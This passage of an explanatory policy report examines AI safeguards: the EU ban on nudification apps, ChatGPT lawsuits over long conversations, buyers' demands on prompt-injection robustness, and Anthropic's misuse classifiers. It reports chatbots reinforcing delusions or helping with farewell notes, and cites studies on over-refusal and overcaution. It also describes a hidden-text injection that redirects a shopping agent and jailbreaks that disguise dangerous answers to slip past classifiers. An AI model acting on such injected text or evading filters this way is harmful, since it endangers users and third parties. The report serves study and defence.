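The ban's weak point is that it gives no acceptable failure rate. Article 5 uses the word "reliably", and under the recital a "sufficiently" reduced likelihood is enough. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a million abusive requests would produce 10,000 pictures. A provider could call that filter reliable because it stops nearly every attempt, while a victim's lawyer could call the outcome reproducible because a persistent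 user will probably get the picture. NIST's 7% limit for spoofing detectors is lenient, but it avoids this dispute by setting a number. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the official interpretation could still change.

The law does not require the model itself to be robust. The recital lists data cleaning and refusal training, which change the model, alongside filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which change the product around it. A firm that controls its own service will probably prefer to filter finished pictures, which can work whatever prompt produced them. But a filter can't tell from a picture whether the person consented, so the safest rule is to refuse to undress any real person, even though this blocks some lawful uses that the regulation deliberately does not prohibit, such as medical images.

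Safeguards that protect adults are easier to test than those that protect children. Consenting adults can upload their own photographs, as the Reuters reporters did, but generating child abuse material may be a crime even in a test. The regulation allows such testing only where national law provides a defence for it, so a provider's ability to check its own safeguards may depend on the country where its testers work. Outside researchers and journalists will find this testing harder still, so the most serious failures get the least independent testing.

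### Models that anyone can download

In April, while legislators were still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban but worried about its reach. In its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that no provider can guarantee that its safeguards won't be bypassed. They wanted providers to be liable if they lacked adequate protection, but not if their protection took considerable effort to defeat. They also argued that anyone who builds an application on a model and removes its safeguards should be liable instead of the original developer. Otherwise, the ban could make it too risky to release open-source models.

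The final text meets most of these concerns. It defines consent in nearly the terms they wanted, covers only identifiable people, and requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, citing open-source releases as an example.

Misuse is harder to prevent when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see misuse or update the model. A filter supplied with such a model offers little protection. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released in 2022, came with one that users could disable by editing a few lines of code.

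The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification", so it's unclear whether deleting the few lines of code that run a filter would count. If it does, the ban falls on whoever runs the altered copy, not on the developer. If it doesn't, developers of open models can't rely on a removable filter and have to build the protection into the model, for example by keeping nude images out of its training data. The ban would then put the most pressure to build robust models on the developers with the least control after release.

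In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) call for a broader ban than AlgorithmWatch does. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 of them, including 46 women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. For 22 members, a page placed links to a nudification app beside the politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, because most of the harm occurs on small sites that are often outside the EU. Their evidence doesn't show which models made the images, but it does suggest that a perfect fix to Grok would leave much of the problem in place.

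### The first days of the ban

On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement. Because these sites exist to make the banned images, regulators only have to find the operators or cut off access, without arguing about the quality of the sites' safeguards.

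The main issue with Grok is its safeguards, and the Commission has the power to pursue it. The regulation lets the Commission enforce the AI Act when an AI system is part of a very large online platform such as X. The Commission is supposed to start with the annual risk assessments that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires from such platforms. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

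## ChatGPT and people in crisis: lawsuits and safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Grok produced harmful pictures when people asked for them, but a chatbot can also fail people who aren't trying to misuse it, simply because they keep talking to it. Dozens of lawsuits accuse OpenAI of harming ChatGPT users in this way, including some who died by suicide and others who lost touch with reality.

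### Why length matters

A language model writes each reply by predicting what should follow the conversation so far. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that most safety training uses short examples with one harmful request and one scored answer. Hundreds of messages into a conversation, the model's input looks little like those examples. It may consist mostly of one person's worries and the model's own sympathetic answers, which makes another agreeable answer more likely. Ordinary users cause this distribution shift without meaning to attack the model.

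Salmani and Lewis tested three models with published weights on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but by the 51st reply only 15% to 44% were. The replies kept getting worse even though the user's messages often became milder, so the history of the conversation probably mattered more than the latest message. A single automated classifier judged every reply. The simulated user wanted forbidden information, so the test was closer to a jailbreak than to a conversation with someone in crisis.

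Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated people with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, worrying replies became more common turn by turn, although no conversation lasted more than ten turns. Validation and reassurance did harm when they reinforced the person's particular problem, such as a delusion. The chatbots gave far fewer worrying replies to simulated healthy adults. The simulated patients were instructed to steer the chatbots towards failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, but the upward trend matches what OpenAI had described a year earlier.

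### From the Raine case to eight states

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. A similar suit was already under way against Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. The judge in that case had let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech.

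OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. There, the company acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company said recent cases had led it to publish sooner than planned.

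In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The commission was gathering information and did not require any company to change a product. California went further in October with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide-related content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and people harmed by a violation of the law can sue. The law sets no test for how a chatbot should behave later in the conversation.

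Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. They claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering (Fortune, 2025). That month OpenAI also answered the Raine family, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also cited its terms of service, which forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

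The count of referrals may be accurate, but it is a weak measure of how well the safeguard worked, because 100 good replies don't rule out a bad one. OpenAI itself had said that its chatbot could give the right answer early in a conversation and a dangerous one later. The chat logs OpenAI cites are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

Courts have moved slowly since then. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In April a federal judge allowed a separate suit over a murder-suicide to continue alongside a state case about the same deaths (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Both judges decided where and how to hear the cases, not whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

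States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their consumer-protection approach had already won $942 million from Meta. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) summarise the allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. A company can reduce its legal risk from such claims by making the product safer or by promising less about its safety.

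In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that his conversations with ChatGPT between January and April 2026 contributed to his death (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). The conversations took place after OpenAI had announced better safeguards, but one alleged failure can't show how often those safeguards fail.

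### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published its results, including four on suicide and self-harm, on 27 October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that staff wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, had outside mental health experts review them, and used them to train and grade the model. OpenAI counts an answer as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with a guide. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice.

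| What OpenAI tested | Who graded | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live conversations | OpenAI's own estimate | GPT-5, August version | 65% fewer undesired answers |
| 630 answers to difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated grading | GPT-5, August version | 91% compliant, up from 77% |
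| Long conversations chosen as likely to fail | Not stated | No earlier figure stated | Over 95% "reliability" |

In the automated tests, undesired answers fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is close to the estimate for live conversations. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says handled mental health emergencies worse than the August GPT-5. The test sets differed, so the gap between these results may mean little. But the clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers, which makes it hard to say what a compliance rate of 91% means beyond agreement with OpenAI's guides.

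Many people are exposed to these failures. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week based on the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. OpenAI's answer to the Raine suit called such use unforeseeable, which is difficult to defend when it is this common.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reports another improvement, a 50% rise in safe responses in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, but the rate must have been 67% or lower, since a 50% rise can't take it past 100%. The May test was therefore much harder than the one behind the 95% figure, or it measured something else. OpenAI also began making "safety summaries", short temporary notes about warning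 signs in earlier chats, so that starting a new conversation doesn't remove the protection triggered in the old one.

### What outsiders found

Independent tests agree that the first reply is now good. They disagree about what follows, partly because they define failure differently.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* by Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a statement of suicidal thoughts, and every chatbot recommended outside help, 99.7% of the time in its first reply. The scripted user then declined up to ten times. Depending on the chatbot, the recommendations continued through an average of 0.01 to 9.94 refusals. All five newer models that the researchers could compare with a predecessor stopped recommending help sooner, and persistence in OpenAI's two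 model lines fell by about half. GPT-5.6 Sol still recommended help after the tenth refusal in 55% of conversations, and its successor GPT-6 Sol did so in 26%.

A model that stops recommending help sooner isn't necessarily less safe. GPT-6 Sol asked about the user's safety in 97% of its replies during the refusals, as its predecessor had. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, but it asked about safety in only 2% of replies. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models through a programming interface, without the consumer apps' extra safety layers, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently.

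*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public products instead. The project, run by Singapore's IMDA, a government regulator, and the research organisation FAR.AI, held 960 conversations of 20 turns with simulated people in crisis. An OpenAI model judged the conversations and flagged any of nine harmful behaviours, such as minimising the risk or discouraging human contact. GPT-5.5 showed at least one in 48% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 47%. Liao and colleagues call these isolated errors because GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 flags per conversation, compared with 15.1 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

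This result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 95% figure. A chatbot that handles 97% of replies correctly will make at least one mistake in 46% of 20-reply conversations, if its mistakes are independent. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether its figure counts replies or whole conversations. A single bad reply may matter more to a person in crisis than the chatbot's average performance.

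Other tests found a smaller decline in longer conversations. In *DistressBench* (2026), 25 leading models averaged 74.2% in single exchanges and 68.5% in conversations with several turns. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found newer models far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. But the newer models still helped with related tasks, including writing farewell notes, when the user's distress should have been apparent.

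### How much the lawsuits changed

The Raine suit very probably explains when OpenAI admitted the problem, but it is a less convincing explanation for the October model, which came out only 38 days later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company had announced work on emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, before the suit. OpenAI has a legal interest in saying this, because admitting that a lawsuit prompted the repair would help the plaintiffs, but GPT-5's launch documents are public.

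The addendum also allows a rough comparison with subjects that were not the focus of the lawsuits. Between the August and October versions, failures fell by 44% and 47% on the two self-harm tests, and by 58% and 56% on two tests about sexual exploitation and sexual content involving minors. Much of the improvement on self-harm may therefore have come from a general upgrade. Scores rose much more for emotional reliance (from 51% to 98%) and for delusions or mania (from 27% to 93%), which suggests training aimed at those problems. However, OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the August scores.

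Work that predates the suit could still have been a response to pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery, and by then the Character.AI case had been in the news for months. The effects of press coverage and litigation are almost impossible to separate because the lawsuits supplied many of the stories.

SB 243 can't have influenced the October model much, because the governor signed it ten days after the release, though OpenAI could have anticipated it. OpenAI also says it had already trained its models to meet the law's clearest requirement, a referral to crisis services.

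Comparisons between companies also suggest that litigation was not the main cause of the safety gains. Character.AI had faced the same kind of lawsuit for longer than OpenAI, yet its characters were among the worst performers in the tests by Liao and colleagues. One of the characters was designed as a bully, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the "best friend" and "therapist" characters did badly too. None of the lawsuits described here names Anthropic, yet it had one of the two best products. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same developer, except at xAI. Pressure probably sped up OpenAI's work and made the company publish measurements, while better models supplied much of the gain. The effect of pressure is clearest in the controls around the model.

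### Caution and age limits

Critics worry that this kind of pressure makes chatbots overly cautious instead of reliable. A company afraid of lawsuits might train its model to recite a hotline number and change the subject, which could leave a lonely person feeling dismissed. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, cites a study in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have overcorrected. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots urged outside help in more than 8,800 replies, but only 2% of those replies asked what was stopping the person from seeking it.

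OpenAI's recent models repeat referrals less often than their predecessors did, so they have not become more cautious in every respect. The company also found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary chats with safety summaries and those without. But users objected in September 2025, when OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT acknowledging the "strong reactions". Such a switch can make the product safer without making the original model more robust.

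Age limits may well make children safer, provided the age estimates are right, but they don't protect adults, who were six of the seven people in the November 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, developed software that estimates a user's age, and in August 2026 launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards and parental controls. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, yet its characters still did badly in 2026.

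## AI agents and prompt injection: what corporate and government buyers demand

A company that wants an AI agent can test several and make the contract depend on the results. An agent is a system built on a language model that answers questions and also takes actions, such as browsing websites, sending email or placing orders. A prompt injection can therefore make it spend its owner's money or give away its owner's files.

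### An order for printer paper

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy one box of printer paper from the cheapest of three online shops. The agent opens the three pages and passes their text to its model with the manager's request. One page contains a line in white text on a white background, telling purchasing assistants that this shop is the approved supplier and that the standard order is ten boxes. The manager would not notice the line, but the model reads it like any other text and may conclude that it should order ten boxes.

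The order goes through because the agent is logged in to the company's account. The shop receives a valid order from a real customer, and the bank sees an ordinary payment. No one has stolen a password or broken into a computer, so conventional security software has nothing to detect. The company now has nine extra boxes and has to persuade the shop to take them back.

The agent's developer loses very little, so it has little reason to pay for better protection. Software contracts usually limit what a seller owes for a customer's losses, and the developer may never hear about the paper.

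The main European security standard for AI, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives the buyer much of the security work. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the "system operator", the business that runs the AI system, so that the operator can plan for it. The operator must also test the system before using it, with the developer's support. This division is partly sensible, because only the operator knows which accounts and files the agent can reach. But it also lets a developer deal with an unsolved weakness just by disclosing it.

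Buyers bear most of the loss, so they have a strong reason to demand robust agents. The people whose photographs Grok altered had the same interest in robustness, but they had no contract through which to demand it.

### What companies check before they buy

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that the share of organisations that said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The 64% comprises 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once. About a third of organisations had no process.

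The World Economic Forum reports that its later survey, run from August to October 2025, had 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. The earlier survey, reported in *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), had 321. With samples of these sizes, sampling error can't explain a rise of 27 points, but a change in who answered might explain part of it. Respondents were also describing their own organisations, and security chiefs are unlikely to want to admit that theirs has no process.

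A "process" may be only a questionnaire that the vendor fills in. Surveys of what companies do once AI is running are less encouraging, though the firms behind them sell the missing protection. One survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals from early 2026 was published by the security company Check Point and reported by the technology news site TechInformed. About 70% of their organisations ran generative AI in production, and 64% had agents in a pilot or in production. Only 17% had broadly deployed runtime controls, which check an AI application's inputs, outputs and tool use while it runs. More than half (56%) had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally. While 45% had written AI security policies, 14% enforced and audited them.

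Check Point bought Lakera, a start-up that makes runtime controls, a few months before the survey. A second survey, which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The question was so broad that this figure may include agents that opened the wrong folder as well as agents that leaked a customer list.

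Even allowing for the vendors' interest, the results are compatible with the World Economic Forum's, because a company can assess a tool before buying it and then run it without controls. This gap matters for prompt injection because the hostile text arrives after the purchase, when the developer may already have replaced the model the company assessed.

### Security firms buy the start-ups

Large security companies responded to the new demand mostly by buying small ones. In August 2024, Cisco announced it was buying Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models and screened their inputs and outputs. Palo Alto Networks announced it was buying Protect AI in April 2025. In August and September 2025, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Check Point bought Lakera, F5 bought CalypsoAI, CrowdStrike bought Pangea and Cato Networks bought Aim Security.

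The Check Point survey suggests why this suited customers. For their main investment over the next year, 37% of respondents planned to consolidate with security suppliers they already used, and 20% preferred the best specialised tools. A company that already pays Cisco or Palo Alto Networks can add AI protection to its contract without vetting a new supplier.

These deals are good evidence that buyers will pay for something labelled AI security, but weaker evidence of demand for robustness, because the start-ups mainly sold filters, monitoring and testing services. Buyers had reason to look for new tools. In the Check Point survey, only 22% of respondents rated their existing web-application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to websites, as effective against prompt injection, and 71% reported more false alarms.

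### What the agents' developers published

Companies that build agents added protections of their own, and some published attack success rates. In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser. In OpenAI's tests, prompt injections succeeded 62% of the time without protections and 23% with them. Operator also asked users to confirm important steps such as purchases, and a second model checked for suspicious pages and could pause the agent.

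Anthropic reported in August 2025 that prompt injection attacks on a trial version of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new protections and 11.2% with them. It also blocked the agent from some kinds of site, including financial services. In November 2025 it reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. Anthropic described 1% as a meaningful risk.

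Google relied more on the software around the model. In December 2025 it described a design for agents in its Chrome browser, where a second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. The second model doesn't receive the web page's text, so a hidden instruction on the page can't affect it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use for a task and asks the user before a purchase.

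In 2024 Microsoft researchers published Spotlighting, a method that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In their tests it cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. Microsoft uses it alongside filters and fixed rules. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

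These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because each chose its own attacks, tasks and number of tries. They also go out of date quickly, since every new model needs a new test. Even a low rate can leave many successful attacks. If a firm has 500 employees and each one's agent visits one page containing a prompt injection a month, the firm faces 6,000 attacks a year. About 670 would succeed at a rate of 11.2%, and 60 at 1%.

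### What the score is worth

Those calculations assume that the published rate holds against the attackers a buyer will face. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, which gives buyers good reason to doubt that assumption. Among the 12, Spotlighting let through about 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of attacks adapted to it. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the share rose from 2% to 96%.

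Commercial products did no better. The 12 defences included Google's Model Armor, a filtering service sold to businesses, and a detector from Protect AI. Adapted attacks got past both more than 90% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues also found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A buyer therefore can't assume that the vendor with the lowest rate on those tests has the best product.

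Keeping a defence secret gave little protection. One defence runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

An ordinary company may do better than these figures suggest, because the researchers used large amounts of computing and their automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would rarely see. But more than 500 people also competed to break the defences, often with limited feedback. Together they succeeded on all of a selected set of cases, compared with 69% for the automated search.

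To interpret a vendor's score, a buyer needs to know who ran the attacks, whether they could adapt them, how many tries they had, which version of the model they tested and the false-alarm rate. The result also depends on the agent's tools, so a test on an agent that only summarises web pages is weak evidence about one that can pay invoices.

### What the Pentagon has to ask for

The largest buyers can write security requirements into contracts. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the US defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, then change the department's contract rules so that suppliers have to follow it. The framework has to cover staff training, insider threats, poisoned training data, theft, tampering by adversaries, monitoring and incident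 reporting.

Most of this protects the AI system itself from theft and tampering. The act covers the model's weights, source code and training data, among other things, and makes the rules stricter where theft or tampering could do more harm. The department could decide that "adversarial tampering" includes prompt injection and require attack tests, but section 1513 doesn't name any test of how a model behaves. It also requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against slowing AI development. It sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress after 180 days.

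Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the AI framework is meant to feed into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. CMMC's second phase, which would have added more assessments by outside bodies, was due to start on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended it in August while a task force reviews the scheme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Contractors' assessments of themselves continue.

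Other parts of the law come closer to requiring tests. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note that the same act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. Section 1512 calls for a review of how the department secures AI, including commercial options for protecting systems while they run, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026). Congress has also told intelligence agencies to develop testing standards and benchmarks for widely available models such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. A Senate bill from October 2026 would add reporting duties for large AI contractors but only voluntary guidance (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

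The Pentagon can write detailed contract terms for AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes standard language implementing President Trump's order against "woke" AI. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output may have broken the rules on factual accuracy and ideological neutrality, and the department can treat non-compliance as a breach of contract. The department relies mainly on documentation, though officials may ask about evaluations and safeguards.

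### Civilian agencies and the ETSI standard

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, sets the general policy for civilian agencies. It advises them to seek demonstrations and tests, "where practicable", in conditions close to those in which they will use the product, including the features of their own networks. Such tests are a good way to find distribution shift, but they will reveal a prompt-injection weakness only if someone on the agency's side simulates an attack.

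The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, has gone further with a new clause for language-model products, including agents, that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated assessments of a model for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers worse. This reporting requirement addresses a weakness of testing before purchase, because a model may change after it passes. But it depends on the contractor noticing the change and judging it to be material.

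The clause also has a requirement designed for agents: contractors must give the government a summary of the steps the system records, both on screen and through a programming interface, and a reasonable way for people to intervene (MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). In the printer-paper example, such a record could show that the agent read the shop's page just before changing the order. Contractors must also report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data.

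Contractors show compliance with statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contractor that builds a product on another company's model may be responsible for meeting the requirements even though it doesn't control the model (Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)). This gives the contractor a reason to press the model's developer for information and better terms, if the developer needs its business.

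Of these documents, only the ETSI standard directly requires a system to resist attacks. Developers and operators must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and must test them before release. The standard uses "shall" for these requirements and "should" for recommendations, which include using independent testers, sharing test results with operators and fully retesting after a major update. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidance from British and American government agencies.

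| Rule | What the supplier must do | Testing under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1513 | Follow security practices in a Pentagon framework | No test named |
| OMB memo | Demonstrate the product if an agency asks | Realistic tests recommended, where practicable |
| GSA clause | Report incidents and weaker guardrails, document checks, supply a record of the agent's steps | Government may run automated assessments |
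| Pentagon terms on "unbiased" AI | Supply documents and answer complaints | Officials may ask about evaluations |
| ETSI standard | Design for resistance to attack and test before release | Required, but the method is left open |

None of the five sets a maximum attack success rate. An agent could meet the ETSI testing requirement even if half of all injections succeeded against it. A buyer could still argue that its maker had not designed it to withstand attack.

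### Has buying made agents more robust?

Published attack rates fell during 2025 as more companies began to assess AI tools. This is consistent with buyers pushing developers to reduce them, but does not show that buyers caused the fall. Anthropic's rate, for example, fell from 11.2% to about 1% in three months, but its model, its safeguards and the test had all changed. Developers also sell much the same models to companies and consumers, so there is no group of agents unaffected by corporate pressure to compare with.

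Federal rules can't explain the improvement, because the GSA clause came almost a year after Anthropic's 1% figure and the OMB memo began to apply to new tenders only in the autumn of 2025. The developers had their own reason to act, since a browser agent that strangers can take over is hard to sell. That is still buyer pressure, but it works through expected sales rather than contract terms. It also didn't prevent the Copilot flaw, which outside researchers found in a product designed for companies with large security departments.

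Suppliers have also pushed back. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) traces the clause through three versions. The March draft banned AI components from outside the United States, and GSA dropped the ban after companies objected. The final version also covers fewer products and fewer incidents than the June draft. Some of these changes made the clause workable. But the government wants the newest models, and only a few companies make them. The same situation led officials to waive Orange Book grades in the 1980s.

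Buyers have had the clearest effect on paperwork and on controls around the model. They still lack an agreed test, like the one that lets a bank specify spoof detection. GSA is working on this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates leading models. Under an agreement described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center will help develop ways to evaluate the performance and security of AI that agencies use. This work will include guidelines for assessing products before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. Agencies will be able to trust the security scores only if the tests use attacks adapted to each product.

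A buyer can limit the damage without waiting for a better test. The ETSI standard requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its job needs. In the printer-paper example, the company could cap the agent's orders at one box and require a person to approve anything larger. The hidden line might still make the agent order from the wrong shop, but it could not get ten boxes delivered. The company could check the cap itself by trying to order two boxes.

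## Misuse filters on the strongest models: safeguards as a condition of release

A company that buys an AI agent can limit what the agent may order, but that doesn't help when the answer itself is dangerous, such as clear instructions for making a chemical weapon. Most people such an answer could hurt are not the developer's customers, so the break-even model predicts that the developer will spend little on protecting them. Yet developers of the strongest models now put a misuse filter between the model and its users, and in 2026 Anthropic held models back because it thought its filters weren't good enough.

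### Written rules and two classifiers

Anthropic named its filter Constitutional Classifiers after the filter's constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes an extract from the rules on chemical weapons, which allow explanations of high-school chemistry or household chemicals and block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

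A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes questions that fall under each rule, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on all of this and a large amount of harmless material. The harmless rules matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

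One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

### From a quarter more computing to about 1%

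To test a prototype filter, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They invited 405 people, and participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unfiltered model would give.

The prototype refused many innocent requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. It raised the share of new jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 14% to over 95%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needing 23.7% more computing. They tested this version only with automated attacks, whereas the impressive result against human attackers came from the prototype.

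People later got past filters of this generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. Four of them worked on all the forbidden questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attackers scattered pieces of a question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. The output classifier missed the disguise because it checked the answer without the question.

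These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The loss varies so much between attacks that a better one could probably avoid most of it.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together, but it cost more to run. To save money, they had a small model check every exchange and pass about 10% to a larger one. The last design adds a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already done those calculations.

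| Filter | Computing cost (2025 design = 1) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design, with separate checks on prompt and answer | 1 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reads both together | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Small model first, larger model for suspicious cases | About 0.3 | 8.8 |
| The same with a probe | About 0.04 | Lower than the others |

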